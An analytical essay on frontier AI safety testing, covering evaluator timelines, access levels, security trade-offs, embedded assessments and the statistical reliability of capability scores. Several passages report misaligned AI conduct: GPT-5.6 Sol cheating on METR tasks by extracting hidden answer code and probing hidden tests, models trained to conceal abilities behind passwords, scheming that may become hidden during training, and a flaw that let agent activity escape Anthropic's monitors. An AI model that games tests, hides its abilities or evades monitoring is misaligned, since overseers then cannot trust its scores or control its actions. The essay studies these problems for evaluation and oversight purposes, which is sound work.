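*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, is the fullest public list of testing periods. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot-checks and corrections, and tells readers to check the originals. At least one attribution is wrong, since a sentence credited to "Stein et al." comes from Charnock and colleagues. The durations below are therefore provisional. They come from this list, except the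 figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and for Apollo's time with Sonnet 4.5, which come from Charnock and colleagues, and the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from the Future of Life Institute.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not given |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
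| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Not named | One week | Not given |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; first access four weeks before release | First access was to a checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before release | Early snapshot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Not given |
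| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First access was to a checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not given |
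| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not given; first access 12 days before release | Two checkpoints |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not named | Longest was over two weeks and up to three | Google made minor changes after its final tests |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's figure. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 20 working days later, on 7 August. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it isn't clear that its access lasted until release.

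A short testing period doesn't prove that a developer broke the Code. The 20-day figure covers only "most" risks and methods, the Code's exemption for similarly safe models may apply, and several of these releases came before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025.

The table shows no steady move toward longer access. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025, then fell to two. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor ten weeks later. Most of the long periods at OpenAI were METR's, so the table isn't good evidence that OpenAI gives testers more time than Anthropic does. In February 2025, METR spent about a week on a model from each company, and SecureBio later got eight days with GPT-5.5.

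Some of the figures also measure how long an evaluator had access, while others measure how long it spent working. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may describe the same period, because three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, its figure is nearly a third shorter than METR's. miclchen could include only tests with a published duration, and these may not be typical.

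### What extra time buys

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks to test a model can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks and try standard prompts, but they usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. Nearly every testing period in the table is short by that standard.

The argument depends on staffing staying constant. A large team with its tests ready could easily get more done in one week than two people starting from nothing could in four. Query limits also affect how much a team can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave outside evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers get, but even these can leave a team waiting to use the model on days that count as access.

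Apollo first had access to a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, but its testing window was shorter. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. A start date therefore doesn't show how long an evaluator tested a model, and a count of organisations with early access can include some that completed no assessment.

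Charnock and colleagues warn that starting earlier can also widen the gap between the tested version and the released one. Evaluators could learn more from three days with the final model than from three weeks with an early checkpoint, depending on what changed. A developer can give evaluators access to both, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-5.5.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version that went through their final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model further and documented all the changes, but added that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card summary didn't mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the card would have assumed that Google had tested the exact version it released.

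### Late and missing system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks later. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), a longer report appeared in late June.

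Gülen (2025) explained in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", although people outside the company could already use it. The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that the model card might have been late and missing safety results either because Google hadn't finished its safety tests before launch, or because it had finished them but decided to withhold the results until all its users had the model. The first would be a testing failure and the second a reporting failure, but the dates alone don't show which occurred.

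In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking commitments it made at a 2024 international summit. They said its April model card lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations and that Google wouldn't confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. If so, anyone who counted outside tests from the April card would have missed them.

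OpenAI published no card when it launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. Its spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). Nolan reported that OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. On this view, readers would have learned little from a GPT-4.1 card about the most dangerous things OpenAI's models could do.

Security researchers objected that businesses would use the model widely. When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI pointed to the "plausible chance" wording in its new Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post on which models should get priority for safety testing. The new framework is dated 15 April, the day after the launch. On launch day, the public version was still the 2023 one, which called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI may still be right about the risk,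 but a short card with the comparison to earlier models would have let outsiders check its argument.

xAI gave no explanation for Grok 4. It released the model in July 2025 without a published safety report, and its representatives didn't answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed or would follow.

A case from February 2026 is harder to judge. On 12 February, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also done additional safety evaluations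 and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that users had a week's access to a frontier model whose evaluations Google hadn't published. That is plausible but unproven, because extra run-time compute could also have raised the score without changing the underlying model. Google's statement would then be accurate, but it wouldn't fully answer the complaint. Earlier tests at ordinary settings wouldn't cover the new mode, and Google's own framework calls for evaluation after a "material increase in performance".

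California's SB 53 already applied by then. If Gallagher is right and the new model was above the law's compute threshold, its transparency report was due on 12 February. If Google is right, a report was due only if the company's framework treats a new reasoning mode as a substantial modification.

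## How outside evaluators choose models and what access they get

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice at the forum's member companies, leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to the developers, who weigh the model, its planned release, the evaluator's qualifications and the risk. The list of models an evaluator has tested depends on which developers gave it access as well as on its own priorities, and it doesn't show which requests developers turned down.

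### How four evaluators choose what to test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a loose rule for selecting models. Before 2025, it wrote that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general-purpose ability. Training compute was one way to identify them, though the institute hoped to develop a better method.

It chose risks by how much harm they could do, whether government had special expertise in them, and whether anyone else was already covering them. It therefore focused its misuse tests on chemistry, biology and hacking, and also worked on autonomous agents, effects on society and safeguards. It tested models both before and after release, partly because results from released models gave it a baseline for new ones. It also wanted to retest existing models when outsiders found new ways to get more capability out of them, which few developers'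 policies treat as a reason to retest.

The institute's pilot scheme had three tiers:

- Light tests were automated and took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests added manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and took one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests could include full red-teaming and studies with human participants, and took several weeks.

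By these estimates, the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been enough only for light tests, unless the institute has become much faster since. The institute also didn't know how well light tests predict the results of heavier ones. If the light tests miss a dangerous ability, they won't trigger the next tier of testing.

Which models the other three evaluators test depends largely on which developers invite them, and this is hard to reduce to a public rule. The evaluators are easier to describe by the risks they study. METR studies AI agents, and its work now extends well beyond the weeks before a launch. In 2026, it published a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a review of one section of an already published Anthropic Risk Report, and a proposal for how outsiders could investigate a model's behaviour after an incident.

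Apollo Research usually tests models for scheming close to release, although it wants to start much earlier. In December 2025, the cybersecurity firm Irregular published a case study of how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking handled a cryptographic challenge.

All four publish at least some of their work, but non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI's approval rule can limit what they say about unreleased models. UK AISI considered the science too young to support safety certificates, so its published results do not certify that a model is safe.

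### What each form of access adds

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help a novice troubleshoot laboratory work on a dangerous virus can question it through the ordinary interface, as any customer would. This shows whether the product gives dangerous help as sold. But if the model refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly, and usage caps may allow too few attempts for a reliable result.

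Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, or switch off the separate filters that screen questions and answers. METR and SecureBio have both worked with such versions.

If the unrestricted model still gives a poor answer, its visible reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it replies, can help the evaluator find out why. It may show that the model lacked the biological knowledge, deliberately withheld it, or suspected a test. This evidence is incomplete because the text can omit the real reasons for the answer.

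With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can train the model further on data it chooses. This can show whether a determined group could bring out an ability that prompting alone doesn't. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or whose weights are published, but it also gives a better upper bound on what other models can do.

Developers can offer other technical access at about the same depth, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one attempt out of 1,000, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities let the evaluator calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. This works best for short answers, since a model could word a long one in many ways.

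Deeper access, to the model's internals, lets the evaluator read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and look for patterns associated with lying or deliberate underperformance. The aim is to find out whether the model is concealing something that neither its answers nor its written reasoning reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in open models that prompting missed. As of January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed frontier model, so the evidence for it comes from open models.

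With internal documents, an evaluator can check whether the company's own tests support its conclusions. Full transcripts might show that the developer gave up after a few simple prompts, or that it tested only the version with safeguards and reported a reassuringly low score. But evaluators can get far less. For one evaluation, METR received only OpenAI's statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

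A developer can share documents at any point in this sequence, but documents don't replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. An evaluator who can only prompt the model would struggle to find one, even with the full training data. Deeper access also takes time to use, so a developer that offers it for only a few days provides less than it seems to.

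### Three access levels and the word "appropriate"

The EU's Code of Practice says outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access but doesn't say which of these forms that includes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Questions and answers, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning and the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities | Full activations, fine-tuning towards goals that the evaluator defines, direct access to filters |
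| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and run-time settings | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |
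| Matching phrase in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is based on the Code's statement that a developer's methods can be appropriate if they meet any of those three descriptions. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum but warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

This reading is partly inference. The Code explicitly mentions giving outsiders access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and to those versions' reasoning, when they monitor a model already on the market. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, since the costs and security risks are similar. That seems reasonable, but a developer could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret.

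The labels also don't match what developers usually do. AL1, labelled "best practice", includes at least 20 business days of access, which is more than many developers give in practice. For AL2, Charnock and colleagues cite cases in which developers gave outsiders fine-tuning, control over settings or log-probabilities. Those cases come from separate projects, some of them several years old, and don't show that any evaluator has received everything in AL2 at once. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, mainly because the remaining risks look manageable.

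A harder problem is that the suggested uses depend on how much more capable a model has become, which the evaluation is partly meant to find out. A developer that considers its April update minor might offer AL1, which doesn't include fine-tuning. If a dangerous ability appears only after fine-tuning, the evaluator will miss it and seem to confirm that the update was minor. The developer and evaluator could agree in advance that a surprising result at AL1 leads to deeper access, much as UK AISI's light tests were meant to lead to heavier ones, but this wouldn't help if the first results gave no hint of the ability.

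### What developers stand to lose

Developers worry that outside access could lead to stolen weights, leaked secrets and a heavy load on their staff. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need and making them demonstrate good security before they get it. How much they need depends on the job. The forum describes three:

- confirming that the developer's own tests were sound
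- testing the model with independent methods
- supplying expertise or extra staff for the developer's own assessments

Outside evaluators who review only the design of a test might need documents but no access to the model. They could notice that a biology test measures ordinary textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but they couldn't tell whether the developer made a mistake in running it. When a company reports an "outside assessment", it may mean this kind of review or several weeks of independent testing.

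The forum and Charnock and colleagues disagree most clearly over whether evaluators should get a model with reduced safeguards. The forum suggests that a model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" to evaluators who use their own methods, while Charnock and colleagues include such a version in the minimum access evaluators should have. Charnock and colleagues have the better argument for tests of dangerous capability, but evaluators need the version with its safeguards on to test refusals.

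The fullest study of the security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. It rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

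The ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, rated as the riskiest type of access overall. It rated high for tampering, for removing safety features and for letting an intruder keep making changes after the evaluation should have ended. Read-only access to internals rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary question-and-answer access was among the least risky types, but it still rated medium for theft because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after a contract ends made nearly every type of access more dangerous.

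Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are theoretical. Most of their real examples don't involve evaluators. One of the closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most evaluators today query a model that stays on the developer's servers, so they couldn't leak it in the same way. The study doesn't cover testing by government regulators, and it was supported by Google, which has its own interest in how much access evaluators get.

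The ratings also apply to access without any precautions. A developer can let an evaluator fine-tune an isolated copy of a model without handing over the weights or changing the version that customers use. Hurel and colleagues recommend such isolation, along with activity logs, background checks and passwords that expire automatically. These precautions should make fine-tuning much safer than its rating suggests, although evaluators would still have to secure any dangerous answers they get from the model.

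The precautions take staff time even when nothing leaks. Engineers have to build secure interfaces, and someone has to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't require a new negotiation. These measures would reduce the work but wouldn't increase the number of qualified evaluators.

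Shared labels for access levels could also save time, but the current ones are used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues put visible reasoning and system prompts in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the same AL1 to AL3 labels, put both in AL2. If a system card reports "AL1 access", a reader can't tell whether the evaluators saw the model's reasoning. For now, a list of what the evaluators received would be more informative than a level.

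### Apollo's case for access during training

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need to see a model before training is finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* relates the argument that scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model may have stopped writing down its reasons or learned to phrase them innocently. An evaluator who receives only the final version would see no sign of the scheming.

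Training can greatly change a model's behaviour in a short time. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. The final version still showed the behaviour, but an evaluator who saw only that version couldn't tell when it had appeared or which part of the training to investigate.

Apollo has also tried to answer the objections about secrecy and delay. A developer can offer checkpoints through the same type of interface as a finished model, so no weights leave the company. Tests can run alongside training without holding up the release. Evaluators could inspect a small sample of the training tasks, because these are mainly sensitive in bulk. As a first step, Apollo could write the tests and let the developer run them.

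The last arrangement protects secrets best but provides the least independence, since Apollo would have to trust the company to run the tests properly and report all the results. The other proposals address much of the concern about stolen weights, but not the limited supply of experts. Apollo would gain work if developers accepted these proposals, but a developer can check the main claim fairly easily by running the same scheming test on several checkpoints and comparing the results with the final model's.

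### Evaluators inside the company

Some risks depend less on the model than on how it is used and monitored. For example, the danger from an agent that works inside a developer's systems might depend on how well staff monitor it, which an evaluator working remotely can't check. Embedded assessments are meant to solve this by giving outsiders employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

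METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the first such exercise at a frontier developer. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which had been fixed by the time METR reported on the work in March. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

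One of the flaws could cause the company's software to mislabel an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester would probably never have found it, even with perfect access to the model. The published account covers whether the monitors notice bad behaviour but doesn't mention a test of what staff do after an alarm, so the pilot examined only part of the system.

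The second embedded assessment followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the attack came about. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved. There were so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

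*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a more permanent design. Evaluators would examine how developers monitor their internal agents and restrict what those agents can reach, and how well aligned their models are throughout training and use. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to tell them why. The paper recommends a continuous presence over occasional visits because companies change their internal systems too quickly for a three-week review to stay accurate. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

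This would also cover models that a company never releases. Pre-deployment tests might miss these models altogether, because a planned public release is what triggers the tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Amodei described Anthropic's arrangement as ongoing.

Embedded assessments carry legal risks for the developer because whatever evaluators write down could come out in court. A federal judge ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as the assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them.

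When evaluators work on a company's premises, the company controls the building, the laptops and what notes may leave. These precautions protect its secrets but also give it influence over the findings, which puts the evaluators' independence at risk. The paper recommends that evaluators keep control of their reports and that companies redact only sensitive details. But it also mentions exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw over an embarrassing discovery before the findings come out. If such clauses exist, evaluators should at least be free to announce that an assessment took place and that the company ended it.

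Evaluators can also lose their independence gradually as they work with a developer. An evaluator who spends a year with a safety team, suggests fixes to its monitoring and then rates the result is partly judging their own work. METR already evaluates unreleased models, tests Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it and reviews sections of its Risk Reports. It published the weaknesses it found, which is a good sign, but Anthropic would still benefit from a review by a second organisation that had no part in the earlier work.

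Evaluators may also hope for a job with the developer they are assessing. The paper suggests a waiting period before they can join one of the developer's competitors, which mainly protects trade secrets. US banking law protects independence better by barring certain senior examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the company under assessment as well as its rivals, but it would make recruitment harder in a field already short of people.

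## What experiments show about the reliability of evaluation results

An evaluator with good access and no conflict of interest can still get a misleading result. The best evidence of how much a score can change while the model stays the same comes from experiments that vary one part of a test, such as the harness, the number of attempts or the marking rules, and keep the rest fixed. Most of these experiments cover only a few models and one kind of task, so the effects may be larger or smaller for other models and tasks.

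### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games rather than a safety test. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026 and published both sets of scores.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gave Astra all the information it needed to play, but the model had to choose what to write in its notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

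| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. More spending wouldn't have closed the gap, because every adapter run cost less than every standard run.

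OpenAI had traced the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out each game again and again. When OpenAI turned on the two settings that prevent this, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the diagnosis.

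Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter score shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous-capability test, the adapter score usually matters more, since an attacker will use whatever setup works best. If a developer had set a cut-off at 80%, Astra would have scored well below or far above it, depending on the harness.

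Comparisons across harnesses are harder to defend. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement but leaves over a third of the benchmark unsolved.

### Elicitation in tests of dangerous abilities

The gap between two good harnesses may be smaller in a hacking test than in puzzle games. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent's hacking performance. They started with an open-weight model and a budget of eight hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. They tried methods such as repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts and further training on the model's own output. The best results on a set of hacking puzzles were more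 than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, so an agent that started at 50% would have reached more than 70%.

Renting that much computing power costs well under $100. A developer that tests only the basic agent will therefore underestimate what even a poorly funded attacker can do with an open-weight model. The result applies less directly to a model that users can reach only through an interface, where the developer can block further training and limit the number of attempts.

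Testers also have difficulty knowing when elicitation has succeeded, because they usually don't know a model's true ability. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* by training models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to elicit those abilities without the password. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning revealed the best-hidden abilities.

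An evaluator who could only prompt the programming models could have tested them for weeks, found little and had no sign that anything was missing. This supports Charnock and colleagues' case for giving evaluators fine-tuning access. But the experimenters hid the abilities on purpose, and nobody has established that ordinary training produces such strong concealment in frontier models.

Testers can sometimes tell that they stopped too early because a model's score was still rising when the budget ran out. The final score is then a minimum estimate of what the model can do. In a UK AISI attack simulation, older models such as GPT-4o soon stopped making progress as testers let them process more text. The Decoder reports that the newest models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, were still improving steeply past one million tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text). A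 tester who stopped there would have underestimated the new models much more than the old ones, and therefore the rate of progress as well.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only a few times. The simulation just mentioned, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and an attempt succeeds if the model takes over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier frontier models. That version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI later reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

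The success rate seems to have doubled, but chance can easily produce a difference like this in ten attempts. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The interval is about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31–83% for 6 in 10, so every rate from 31% to 60% is compatible with both results. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, also gives little evidence of a difference. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 37% of the time. The institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%.

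These results show that both versions can take over this network without help, and a single success by each would have been enough to show this. Ten attempts may be enough if a capability threshold depends on whether a model can do something at all, but they can't establish that the newer version is twice as good.

The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had solved it. This is further evidence that the model improved, but it is modest by itself. If the first version also had ten attempts, a result of 0 against 3 would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

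A low success rate isn't very reassuring when an attacker can easily try many times. At 11%, the bottom of the first version's interval, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 28%.

Real attackers may not get 20 attempts, because a failed one can alert the defenders. The institute's simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring. The Wilson interval doesn't account for these missing defenses or for differences between companies' networks. A thousand more attempts would narrow the interval for this network but wouldn't show how the model would perform on a well-defended one.

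AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. This is hard to confirm statistically from "The Last Ones" alone, but AISI's conclusion is a good reason not to rely on a test of an early version.

### When models outgrow a test

METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may take much less time.

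Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and METR was running out of them. The suite it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five took 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Even if a model solved all five, the lower bound of the Wilson interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would be 57%.

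METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs of the same task often give the same result, so 30 runs on five tasks provide much less information than single runs on 30 different tasks. For example, METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

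Models reached the ceiling of a UK AISI cybersecurity test sooner than the institute expected. UK AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with no planted route for attackers, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

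GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts (Wilson interval 76–100%), so there is little doubt that it can usually do this. But the test gives almost no information about how much further its abilities go. Evaluators can still compare speed and cost (a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168), but neither is evidence of whether the model could break into a harder network. The institute said the models' abilities probably exceed what it had shown.

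METR has added new tasks to address the ceiling of its earlier tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others have answers that can't be checked automatically. In one task, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

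According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are compatible only if a design can pass the bar without being useful. Open-ended tasks leave more room for strong models to improve, but the results depend, as here, on what the graders mean by good work.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

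Scoring can be difficult even when a computer checks the answers. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

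The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

- If they counted as failures, which is METR's normal rule, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR left them out, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they counted as successes, it was over 270 hours.

Each rule makes a questionable assumption. A model that steals an answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model. Counting it as a success treats stealing the answer as the skill the test was meant to measure. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

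METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is an expert judgment based on several sources, some of them under the developer's control, rather than a result of the time-horizon test.

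A model that cheats by exploiting holes in a test environment also shows that it has a skill useful for hacking and that it sometimes breaks rules to reach a goal. METR thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

### From test scores to effects in the world

Even a correct score does not show what people could do with the model. The best direct evidence in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. It divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus from its genetic material.

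Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and the upper end would mean that the models had doubled the completion rate.

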